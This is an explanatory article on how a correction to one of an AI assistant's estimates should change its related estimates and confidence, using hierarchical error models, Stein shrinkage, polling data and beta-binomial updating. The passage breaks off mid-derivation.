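# How far one correction should spread to an AI's related beliefs

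## What can one correction tell you about other estimates?

Belief revision is the change a person or machine makes to its beliefs in response to new information. Often that information is a correction, meaning information that the true value differs from an earlier estimate. Replacing the wrong figure is easy, but deciding what to do about other estimates from the same source is harder, because some of them may be wrong for the same reason. Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, face this problem whenever they give a list of figures and the user can check only one.

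Suppose a user asks an assistant for the populations of ten cities in one (invented) country. The assistant gives Northport as 500,000 and Eastfield as 550,000, and the ten figures add up to 5 million. The user then produces a census figure of 600,000 for Northport, 20% above the estimate, but no figures for the other nine cities. Whether and how the assistant should revise its other nine estimates depends on why the Northport figure was wrong, and at least four explanations fit.

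### Why the first number might be wrong

The assistant may have learned its figures from texts based on an old census. If the country's population has grown since then, most of the nine are also too low by roughly the same fifth, though by more in boom towns and less in places people have been leaving. Old census data are fairly common. *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of bias in multilingual models, had to use Indian language data from 2011, the year of the country's last official census. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls answers that were once right "stale recall" and answers that never were "confabulation". In the paper's tests, for instance, an older Llama model was asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026 and named a former coach, Tuchel.

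Or the two figures may describe different areas. The assistant may have given the population inside Northport's legal limits, while the user's table covers the whole metropolitan area. Both figures would then be correct for the areas they describe. The other nine estimates probably use the same narrow definition, so they would also be lower than the table's figures, but by very uneven amounts, since some cities draw their limits tightly and others include large areas of countryside. Adding 20% to every city would therefore be a poor correction. A real change of definition gives an idea of how uneven the differences can be. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that the UN's population division now applies one common definition of a city, based on population density, where it used to rely on each country's own. Jakarta went from 30th in the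 world in the 2018 edition to first, with 42 million people, and Tokyo fell from first to third.

A third possibility is that the assistant simply misremembered Northport. In that case the correction has almost no bearing on Eastfield or the rest.

Finally, the assistant may be overconfident in general. Say it had claimed to be 95% sure that Northport had between 450,000 and 550,000 people. The census figure lies well outside that range. If the assistant's ranges are generally too narrow, it can keep the nine other values, since nothing suggests that they are too high or too low, but it should widen their ranges.

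The old census and the mix-up over boundaries are both shared error sources, causes that make several estimates wrong at once. A slip of memory about Northport is an item error, the part of an error that belongs to one estimate alone. Measurement science draws a similar distinction between systematic and random error. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, defines systematic error as the mean of infinitely many measurements of the same thing under the same conditions, minus the true value. Random error is the rest of the error in a single result. But if the assistant misremembers Northport the same way every time someone asks, its error is systematic by this definition even though it doesn't affect the estimate for Eastfield.

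Estimates can share a source of error other than a document. According to UN DESA, earlier UN city projections tended to be too high because a single global model imposed fast urban growth on many developing countries. Language models can also err mostly in one direction. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics. On questions from a US health survey, the median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Someone who learned that one of those answers was too low would have had a decent reason to raise others, at least for common conditions, though the models did well on rare ones.

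### Putting numbers on the explanations

Bayesians weigh explanations like these by giving each a probability, which they interpret as a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The prior is the set of degrees of belief that someone holds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior is the set they hold afterwards. To get from the prior to the posterior, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, they set the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1.

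The arithmetic is simpler with only two of the explanations: either all ten figures come from an old census, or the assistant recalled each city separately, with separate errors. Suppose the prior probability of the old census is 0.30. If the figures come from that census, the chance that a checked figure is about 20% too low might be 0.5. If the assistant recalled each city separately, the chance might be 0.1, because the errors would go in both directions and vary in size.

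| Possibility | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Old census, and Northport about 20% low | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Old census, and some other result | 0.15 | 0 |
| Separate recall, and Northport about 20% low | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Separate recall, and some other result | 0.63 | 0 |

Belief in the old census has risen from 30% to 68%. The jump is this large because the gap had a 0.1 chance of appearing under separate recall. If that chance were 0.4, the posterior would be 35%. The posterior also depends on the prior, so someone who began at 60% would end at 88%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute among Bayesians about which priors are acceptable. A claim that an AI system under-updated or over-updated (changed a belief less, or more, than the evidence warrants) therefore only makes sense relative to a stated model.

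An estimate of a quantity also needs a measure of spread, usually the standard deviation. On a bell curve, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two. The assistant's range of 450,000 to 550,000 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 25,000, and the census figure is four standard deviations from the centre. If the range had been accurate, a miss at least that large would happen about six times in 100,000. So something was wrong with the range, even if the assistant's only other problem was old data, because it should have allowed for the chance that its data were old.

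How far to trust a model's stated confidence depends on its calibration, or how closely that confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. About 80% of answers given at 80% confidence should be correct, and about 95% of 95% ranges should contain the true value. The ranges that Hobor and colleagues collected contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Those models date from 2025, and results for newer ones vary a lot with the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It gave itself 62% on average and solved nine, or 10%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a closely related model almost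 perfectly calibrated at spotting fake faces, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found Claude models underconfident when they guessed who wrote a text. It is therefore reasonable to suspect general overconfidence in the ten-cities case, but a track record on population figures would be much better evidence of it than a single miss.

A model can also be poorly calibrated and still tell better answers from worse ones. In the conjecture experiment, the model's probabilities were far too high, but they were still useful for choosing where to start. When a problem it went on to solve was compared with one it failed on, the solved problem had received the higher probability about 71% of the time.

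### Shifting, widening and recomputing

The Eastfield figure is a related estimate, meaning another estimate by the same model whose error may share a cause with the corrected one. The assistant can shift the value, say from 550,000 to 660,000, or keep it and widen the uncertainty around it. It should mainly shift the value if the cause was an old census, and mainly widen the uncertainty if the cause was general overconfidence. When the cause is unclear, it should do both. With the posterior above, there is a 68% chance that Eastfield now has around 660,000 people and a 32% chance that the original figure was about right, so the best single guess is between the two and should have a wider range than before. How far to shift depends on the error correlation (ρ), which measures how strongly an error on one estimate predicts an error on another, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. The drop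 in confidence should depend on how surprising the miss was.

Recomputing means updating whatever was calculated from the corrected figure. If Northport's population is corrected from 500,000 to 600,000, its 1,500 hospital beds come to 2.5 per 1,000 people instead of 3, and the ten-city population total rises by 100,000 even if the other nine estimates stay the same. The assistant can make these changes without knowing what caused the error. However, the results will be right only if the correction is, and users sometimes misread tables too.

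But the uncertainty of the total depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause. The standard guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) has an example much like the ten cities. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. All ten inherit the same error, so their total is uncertain by 1 ohm, not the 0.32 ohm that treating the errors as independent would give. For ten city estimates, each with a standard deviation of 25,000 people, the total has a standard deviation of 250,000 if the errors are fully shared and about 79,000 if they are independent.

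An assistant can get the response badly wrong in two ways. Suppose first that the error came from the old census and all ten figures should be a fifth higher. An assistant that changes only Northport, to 600,000, reports a total of 5.1 million when the true total is 6 million. The original list also correctly ranked Eastfield above Northport, but the changed list mixes figures from two dates and puts Northport ahead.

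Suppose the assistant's only mistake was misremembering the figure for Northport. If it apologises for all ten figures and raises each by 20%, it makes nine good estimates wrong and gets a total of 6 million instead of 5.1 million. A milder overreaction is to leave the numbers alone but warn that none of them is reliable. The user may then throw away nine usable figures, and the assistant's confidence in them is too low, which is also a failure of calibration.

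### Where a language model keeps a correction

What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into more text. A user's correction goes into the context, the text the model processes each time it writes a reply, and leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and explains that earlier turns stay in it in full, up to a million tokens (word fragments) for the company's current models. When the user next asks about Eastfield, the context contains the original list, the wrong Northport figure and the census figure. Any change in the answer caused by this earlier text is in-context revision.

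A new conversation starts without the correction, so the old figure may well return unless the product saved a note. Recall also gets worse as the context fills up. When a conversation becomes too long, an app may replace the history with a summary, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns can lose details. A summary might keep the new Northport figure but leave out that the old one came from an outdated census, which mattered for the other nine.

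Still, *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a prompt has the same effect on a model's output as a particular change to its weights would, even though the weights stay the same. There is some evidence that this effect resembles Bayesian updating. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences of symbols from artificial random processes with hidden states. They could read something close to an ideal Bayesian's posterior from the models' internal activity. This suggests that the machinery for sensible updating exists, but symbol sequences from a fixed process are much cleaner evidence than one remark about a census, so it remains unclear how well that machinery works in conversation.

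### Reading a model's confidence

A shift is visible in the answer. Widening is harder to see, and researchers have three main ways of looking for it.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage or a range. This works with any model, but the quality of the estimates varies widely. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated percentages with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

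At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the company that runs the model makes these probabilities available, researchers can combine them into a probability for the whole answer. They can also give better ranges than the ones the model states. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Its stated 99% ranges contained the true answer 64% of the time, while ranges built from its token probabilities contained it 90% of the time. But an answer's probability also depends on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt. The average probability of the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question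 and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

The remaining method is repeated sampling, which means asking for Eastfield's population twenty times and seeing how much the answers vary. This method can miss errors that come from a shared source. A model that learned every figure from the same old census may give the same outdated number all twenty times, and that consistency will look like knowledge. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) saw this on 100 trivia questions. All the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did, though rewording the request changed the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

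All this makes it hard to tell whether a correction has widened a model's uncertainty about Eastfield. The correction adds new text to the conversation, and new text can change the readings for reasons unrelated to doubt. A fair test would need a second conversation for comparison, identical except that the user confirms the Northport figure instead of correcting it.

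## How far should a related estimate move when errors share a bias?

The Eastfield estimate should rise by the full 20% if the Northport error came from an old census, and should not change if the AI just misremembered Northport's figure. But real errors often combine both causes, and the user's table shows only the total. A standard statistical model therefore splits each error into a shared part and an item error, which is specific to one estimate. How far Eastfield should move depends on which part tends to be larger.

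### Splitting one error into two parts

Count an error as the true value minus the estimate, in percent of the estimate, so that Northport's error is +20%. The model assumes that

error on a city = shared bias + item error

The shared bias is the same for all ten cities. The assistant doesn't know its value in advance, so the model uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) for it, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Each city's item error is drawn independently from another normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is a hierarchical model, a probability model in which individual errors depend on an uncertain group-level quantity.

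The square of a standard deviation is a variance, and the variances of independent parts add up. The error on any one city therefore has a variance of τ² + σ². Two cities have only the shared bias in common, so the error correlation between them is the shared fraction of that variance:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Now the user reveals that Northport's error is d. The assistant can't tell how much of d is shared bias, but its best guess is to divide d in proportion to the two variances, attributing ρd to the shared bias and the rest to Northport's own item error. Eastfield has the same shared bias plus its own item error, which is still as likely to be positive as negative. Eastfield's expected error is therefore ρd.

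The correction also reduces the uncertainty about Eastfield. It removes a fraction ρ of the variance of the shared bias and leaves τ²(1 − ρ). Eastfield's item error still contributes σ², because nobody has checked Eastfield. The total variance of the error on Eastfield is now (τ² + σ²)(1 − ρ²), which is 1 − ρ² times its value before the correction.

Suppose τ and σ are both 10%. Each city's error then has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and a standard deviation of 14.1%, and ρ is 0.5. We attribute half of Northport's 20% correction to the shared bias, so the other nine estimates rise by 10% and Eastfield goes from 550,000 to 605,000. The variance of the shared bias drops from 100 to 50. Adding the item error's variance of 100 gives the error in each of those nine estimates a variance of 150, or a standard deviation of 12.2%.

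The total for the ten cities becomes 5.55 million, halfway between the total with only Northport changed and the total with every city raised by a fifth. If the cities are of similar size, the standard deviation of the total falls from about 524,000 to 352,000. The total's uncertainty falls more than any single city's because most of it came from the shared bias.

These answers depend on the assumptions. Under the earlier model, with its 68% chance of an old census, the best guess for Eastfield would have been about 625,000 instead of 605,000.

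### Less trust in the old figure, more in the new one

The correction lowers the chance that Eastfield's true population is within 10% (55,000) of the original estimate of 550,000 from 0.52 to 0.45. This happens even though the standard deviation falls, because the centre of the bell curve moves to the revised estimate of 605,000. The revised estimate has a 0.59 chance of being within 55,000 of the true population.

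So if the user asks "how sure are you of your other numbers now?", the assistant should be less confident than before if it has kept its original list. If it has revised the list, it should be slightly more confident in the new numbers than it originally was in the old ones.

A small miss is reassuring even for the old list:

| Error on Northport | Shift in the other nine | Standard deviation afterwards | Chance that an original figure is within 10% |
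|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.2% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 5% | 12.2% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 10% | 12.2% | 0.45 |
| 40% | 20% | 12.2% | 0.20 |

An error below about 13% makes the original figures more credible than their initial 0.52, because the assistant expected errors of around 14% and did slightly better.

The third column never changes because the calculation treats τ and σ as known. If the assistant were unsure how large its errors usually are, a 40% miss would leave it less certain than an exact estimate would.

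### More than one correction

Say the user checks k cities and finds an average error of d̄. Averaging leaves the shared bias untouched but cuts the variance of the item errors to σ²/k. Putting σ²/k in place of σ² gives the share of d̄ that belongs to the shared bias:

kτ² / (kτ² + σ²)

With τ and σ both at 10%, the share is k/(k + 1). If the average error stays at 20%, the unchecked cities move as follows:

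| Cities checked | Shift in each unchecked city | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 11.2% |
| 9 | 18% | 10.5% |

As corrections to other cities accumulate, the shift approaches 20% and the standard deviation approaches 10%, the size of Eastfield's own item error, which those corrections can't remove.

A second correction can also undo part of the first. If the next city the user checks turns out to be 4% smaller than originally estimated, the average error is 8% and the remaining cities should be 5.3% above their original values. The assistant has already raised them by 10%, so it should now lower them to that level. It needs the original list to do this, because the formula applies to errors in the original estimates.

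A correction should also carry less weight when the corrected item is likely to have a large error of its own. If the assistant knew Northport's population very badly, with an item error of 30% instead of 10%, the shared part of its variance is only 100 out of 1,000. The same 20% miss then moves the other nine estimates by 2%.

### Biases inside biases

Some biases affect more estimates than others. An assistant might underestimate figures of every kind and also have outdated data for the cities of one country. Suppose the variance of 200 consists of 20 from a global bias in everything it estimates, 100 from a bias in one domain (here, city populations), and 80 from error specific to the individual item.

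The estimates for any two cities now share both the global and the domain bias, which account for 120 out of 200. The 20% error on Northport therefore moves the estimates for the other cities by 12%. The assistant's estimates on other subjects, such as river lengths, share only the global bias with Northport's, which accounts for 20 out of 200, so they should move by 2%.

Correcting more cities does little to improve the river estimates. Even if the user checked so many cities that their common bias was known to be exactly 20%, only a sixth of it (20 out of 120) would count as global, and the river estimates would rise by 3.3%. They would rise by 3.6% after just one correction to a city and one to a mountain height, each 20% too low. Two corrections from different subjects are therefore better evidence of whether an assistant generally guesses low than any number from one subject.

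### Partial pooling and Stein's paradox

Statisticians call this kind of compromise partial pooling. Leaving the other nine estimates alone treats each city as a separate problem (no pooling). Raising all nine by 20% treats the ten errors as one (complete pooling). A 10% shift lies between these extremes, and τ and σ determine the size of the shift.

In the best-known demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict how each would hit for the rest of it. Because 45 at-bats involve a lot of luck, they pulled every average towards the group mean, keeping only 21% of each player's distance from it. The total squared error was 5.01, compared with 17.56 when they predicted that each player would keep hitting at his early average.

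The 21% is calculated the same way as ρ. A batting average after 45 at-bats is a noisy measurement of a player's skill, just as Northport's error is a noisy measurement of the shared bias. In both cases, the share to keep is the variance of the thing being measured, divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. The 21% was estimated from the 18 averages themselves, which were hardly more spread out than luck alone would have made them, so the players probably didn't differ much in skill.

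The paradox is a theorem that Charles Stein found and later sharpened with Willard James. For three or more quantities measured with normally distributed errors, pulling the measurements towards a common point in this way lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. However, the gain is large only if the true values lie close to the common point, and for unrelated quantities it will usually be tiny. The theorem is therefore no reason to move an estimate about a river because an estimate about a city was wrong.

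The theorem also guarantees an improvement only in the total error. Pulling towards the mean gave better predictions for 15 of the 18 players and worse ones for three, including Roberto Clemente, already known from other years as an exceptional hitter. He had started at .400, the method predicted .290, and he hit .346. Efron and Morris suggested a cap on how far the method may move any one player. One version put Clemente at .334 and lowered the total error a little further. A tighter cap gave a still better prediction for Clemente but raised the total error. Similarly, if an assistant has a separate and more recent source for one of its ten cities, it shouldn't move that city's estimate with the rest.

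Efron and Morris's second example used rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. Some of the rates were based on very few blood samples. The highest measured rate was 0.293 above what the city's age structure would predict, with a standard error of 0.304, and the method cut this difference to 0.035. The next city's difference was 0.214, with a standard error of only 0.039, and the method reduced it only to 0.192.

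### Election polls

The ten cities and the 10% figure are invented. Election polls are a good source of real data on shared error because many firms estimate the same number and the election then reveals the true value.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level US elections with the results. The typical (root mean square) error in a candidate's share of the vote was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the published margins of error implied. The 95% confidence intervals based on sample size alone contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

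They then fitted a hierarchical model much like the one for the cities, with one bias for all polls of the same election and extra scatter for each poll. Ignoring direction, the shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When they tried the method on simulated polls without any bias, they got only 0.2 points, so the result isn't an artefact of the model. One likely cause is that pollsters use similar rules for guessing who will vote, so an unexpected turnout makes their polls wrong in the same direction.

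These figures give a rough estimate of ρ. Individual Senate polls had a typical error of 3.7 points. If the shared biases follow a bell curve, they account for about half of the variance, so ρ is about 0.5 for two polls of the same Senate race. ρ is similar for polls of governors' races and nearer 0.35 for presidential polls. With ρ at 0.5, averaging twenty Senate polls reduces the typical error from 3.7 points to about 2.7. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it to 0.8.

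Polls for different offices in the same state and year also tended to be biased in the same direction. The correlation between the bias in Senate polls and the bias in polls for governor was 0.45, and the correlations for the other pairs of offices were 0.50 and 0.39. So if a state's Senate polls turn out to be biased 4 points toward the Republican, its polls for governor are probably biased about 2 points the same way.

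But what counts as bias depends on how the polls are grouped. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that their model has no term for firms that always lean one way, so this lean ends up in the scatter. Someone comparing polls by the same firm in different states would call that lean a shared bias. The "twice the margin" result is also not fully general. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the paper, objected that bias doesn't shrink or grow with sample size, and Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the factor of two shouldn't become a rule.

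In the US midterms of November 2026, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). This time the error is measured on the lead over the Republican, where errors are about twice as large as on one candidate's share. The miss was almost the same for the Senate, the House and governors, at 3.2 or 3.3 points, and Democrats did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, also found that the polls generally understated Democrats' advantage.

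The polls missed the Georgia Senate result by almost 10 points. Someone who saw that result first should have adjusted the forecasts for the other states too, since most of them were off in the same direction. But moving them all by 10 points would have been worse than leaving them alone, because the average Senate miss was 3.3 points.

### Asking the same model again

A user who can't check Eastfield's population might instead ask the assistant for it twenty times and average the answers. Unlike polls of one race, which at least come from different firms, these answers all come from the same assistant. Averaging them reduces the scatter between answers but not the shared bias or Eastfield's item error. If the answers scatter by 5% around the assistant's usual figure, on top of the 14.1%, averaging twenty of them lowers the standard deviation from 15.0% to 14.2%, a smaller reduction than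 the correction to Northport achieved by itself.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared error using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 rough-estimate questions. They split each error into the model's overall bias, an error common to all of the model's answers to that question, and the scatter of the individual answer. The errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906.

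If n answers are equally correlated, with correlation r between each pair, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. For thirty answers with r = 0.906, the formula gives 1.1, and adding more answers would not raise it above that. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this limit for dependent sources in general. For the median model, averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

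Letting copies of a model discuss their answers didn't help either. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared had hardly changed.

True values did better at removing the shared bias. When Fortuna and Bertalanič recalibrated each model on questions with known answers and tested it on others, the overall bias disappeared. But the gain was modest. The error of the thirty-answer teams was 4.3% below that of a single answer, compared with 1.5% without recalibration. Most of the error was specific to individual questions, so corrections to other questions can't reduce it.

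Their models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and answered without an extended reasoning mode. Reasoning may make repeats even less informative. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that, in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on. Asking for several estimates in a single reply doesn't avoid the problem, because the model writes each one with the previous ones in its context. Jhang (2026) found in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that the average error on probability problems rose by 2.75 percentage points when models were asked to weight such estimates by how likely each one was.

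Asking a different model gives a better second opinion than asking the same model again. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions about future events combined four models. Removing Grok 4 hurt the team most, even though it ranked only third in accuracy by itself, because its forecasts were the least like those of the other leading models. But different models share errors too. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between answers by two different models was 0.59, so thirty such answers carry as much information as 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models agree with each other on wrong answers more than weak ones do.

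### When the guesses for τ and σ are wrong

One correction isn't enough to estimate τ and σ separately. A 20% miss on Northport could come from a large shared bias and small item errors, or the reverse, so the assistant has to get ρ from somewhere else, such as its record on similar questions. The starting guess matters less when there are many results. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues changed their starting assumption about the size of the bias from about 1 point to about 25 and got much the same answers from their 4,221 polls. Efron and Morris recommend estimating the spread from the data because a fixed guess can lead to gross errors.

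The table shows the typical error left in a related estimate, averaged over many corrections, when each error has a standard deviation of 14.1%.

| True ρ | Leave it alone | Move by half the correction | Move by the full correction | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1% | 15.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 14.1% | 12.2% | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| 0.9 | 14.1% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Moving an estimate does harm on average once the shift is more than twice the right size. At ρ = 0.5, applying the whole 20% to every city is exactly as bad as ignoring the correction. If the assistant assumes ρ is 0.5, it does about one percentage point worse than doing nothing when the true value is 0.1, but almost six points better when the true value is 0.9. Under this model, a moderate shift is therefore a fairly safe choice for estimates that plausibly have a common source.

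Assuming the wrong ρ also makes the stated uncertainty wrong. An assistant that assumes a ρ of 0.5 will report a standard deviation of 12.2% in every case, which is too small if the true ρ is 0.1 and too large if it is 0.9. The assistant can also get the shift right but the range badly wrong, because the shift depends only on the ratio of τ to σ, while the range also depends on their sizes. The assistant's original range for Northport implied a standard deviation of 5%. If it used that figure and split the variance evenly, it would still raise Eastfield by 10%, but would report a standard deviation of only 4.3%.

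A shared source of error can also push estimates in different directions. All 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. If such a model's estimate of a small quantity turns out to be too high, its estimate of a very large one is more likely to be too low. Assuming the same bias in every estimate would lower the large estimate, moving it the wrong way.

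The bias may also have changed since someone last measured it. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from AAPOR, the professional association of US pollsters, found that polls overstated the Democrats' margin by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. By then many pollsters were adjusting their samples to match how people said they had voted before. In 2026 the polls understated the Democrats' margin, and Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, asks whether those adjustments were partly to blame. Morris mostly blames the models of who would turn out, especially those that relied heavily on past voting. A forecaster who had averaged the three earlier errors and taken another 3.5 points off the Democrats' lead in 2026 would have doubled the miss to about 7.

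## When should confidence in other answers fall?

A forecaster who knows that polls often miss, but not which way they will miss next, has good reason to widen the range around a forecast but no reason to move the forecast itself. An AI assistant is in the same position when its answers are similarly unreliable but not biased in one direction. Some answers, such as the name of a river, can't be moved up or down at all. Suppose the assistant also tells the user which river each of the ten cities stands on, and gets Northport's river wrong. That error can make the assistant less confident in the river it named for Eastfield, but it gives no reason to name a different one.

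### One miss and one success

Let m be the assistant's average accuracy, the chance that any one of its ten river answers is right before any are checked. The error correlation ρ now measures how strongly a wrong answer about one city predicts a wrong answer about another. If the answers were independent, those for Northport and Eastfield would both be right with probability m². A positive correlation adds ρm(1 − m) to the probability that both are right and to the probability that both are wrong. It subtracts the same amount from each of the two outcomes in which only one is right.

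| | Eastfield right | Eastfield wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northport right | m² + ρm(1 − m) | m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) |
| Northport wrong | m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) | (1 − m)² + ρm(1 − m) |

The bottom row adds up to 1 − m, the chance that Northport is wrong. Dividing its first entry by that total gives the confidence that Eastfield is right after a miss on Northport:

m(1 − ρ)

The top row adds up to m, and the same step gives the confidence after a success:

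m + ρ(1 − m)

With an accuracy of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, a miss lowers confidence in Eastfield to 0.81 and a success raises it to 0.91. The miss has nine times the effect but is one-ninth as likely, so the expected confidence stays at its starting value, 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.90. The expected confidence equals the accuracy, m, for any accuracy and any correlation.

An assistant that loses confidence after misses has to gain a little after successes. Suppose it is 90% confident in its answers, cuts that confidence by a tenth after each miss, and doesn't raise it after successes. Before the user checks an answer, the assistant can already work out that its confidence will average 0.891 after the check. But if it expects evidence it hasn't seen to make it less confident, it should be less confident now. Bayesians call such conflicting beliefs incoherent. The losses also accumulate. If the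 assistant is right 90% of the time, it should expect five misses in 50 checks, which would lower its confidence to 0.53 even though its accuracy matched its original estimate.

### How much one answer should count

The correlation comes from not knowing how accurate the assistant is on this subject. Call its true accuracy on the country's rivers θ. If the assistant knew θ, a miss on Northport would tell it nothing new about Eastfield. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the general relation for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on a hidden success rate. In the notation used here, it is

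ρ = Var(θ) / (m(1 − m))

where Var(θ) is the variance of the possible accuracies.

The usual choice for the spread of θ is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and the resulting model is the beta-binomial. It has a simple interpretation. The assistant starts as if it had an imaginary record of n earlier answers, of which a share m were right, and each real check adds one answer to the record. The number n is the prior strength. After one miss the record still has nm right answers, but now out of n + 1, so confidence is nm/(n + 1). That equals m(1 − ρ) with

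ρ = 1/(n + 1)

Starting from 0.90, the results depend heavily on n:

| Prior strength n | Error correlation ρ | Spread of possible accuracies (standard deviation) | After one miss | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 21 points | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 9 points | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 points | 0.89 | 0.90 |

A prior strength of 1 describes an assistant that knows some subjects almost perfectly and others hardly at all, so a single wrong answer strongly suggests that it knows that subject poorly. At a prior strength of 100, the assistant is about equally good at every subject, and a single wrong answer is mostly due to chance.

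More checks extend the record. With n at 10, three misses in a row lower confidence from 0.90 to 0.82, then 0.75, then 0.69. Each miss lowers it less than the one before because the record is getting longer.

How far confidence should fall also depends on how many answers the user checked, since people rarely report that an answer was right. If the user checked only Northport, confidence in the other rivers should fall to 0.82. If the user checked Northport and nine other answers of the same kind and mentioned only the wrong one, the record is nine right out of ten, and confidence in the unchecked answers should stay at 0.90 whatever n is. The assistant often can't tell which happened, so it would be reasonable to ask.

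### Finding the prior strength

A developer can estimate n from past results. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) estimates ρ from how much rates vary among control groups from earlier studies, then sets the prior strength to (1 − ρ)/ρ. For an assistant, each group could be a subject, and its rate the share of right answers. The estimate of ρ is sometimes negative by chance, in which case the paper replaces it with 0.00001. This gives a prior strength of about 100,000, so a single miss barely changes confidence in the other answers.

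The groups have to match the question, though. Bay and Yearick measured ρ between 0.41 and 0.61 for Llama 3 models on mathematics problems, but this is the correlation between repeated attempts at the same problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 27% of its attempts right on the harder of two problem sets, with a ρ of 0.48. By the formulas above, one success raises the chance that another attempt at the same problem succeeds to 0.62, and one failure lowers it to 0.14. Most of this effect is due to some problems being much harder than others, so it would be a mistake to use 0.48 for questions about two different rivers.

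Their data also bear on whether a model does worse in some sessions than in others. They compared five separate sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 problems 256 times. The part of the correlation due to differences between sessions was 0.0007, or practically nothing. A wrong answer is therefore better evidence about the model's ability in that subject than about the session. But those attempts all started from the same prompt, so the result may not hold in a conversation that already contains a wrong answer and a correction.

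### When the assistant was surer of one answer than another

So far every answer has had the same confidence. Now let the assistant hold the checked answer with confidence m₁ and the related one with confidence m₂. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use a standard formula for the chance that two correlated events both happen:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

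Subtracting this from m₂ leaves the chance that the related answer is right and the checked one wrong. Dividing by 1 − m₁ gives the confidence in the related answer after a miss:

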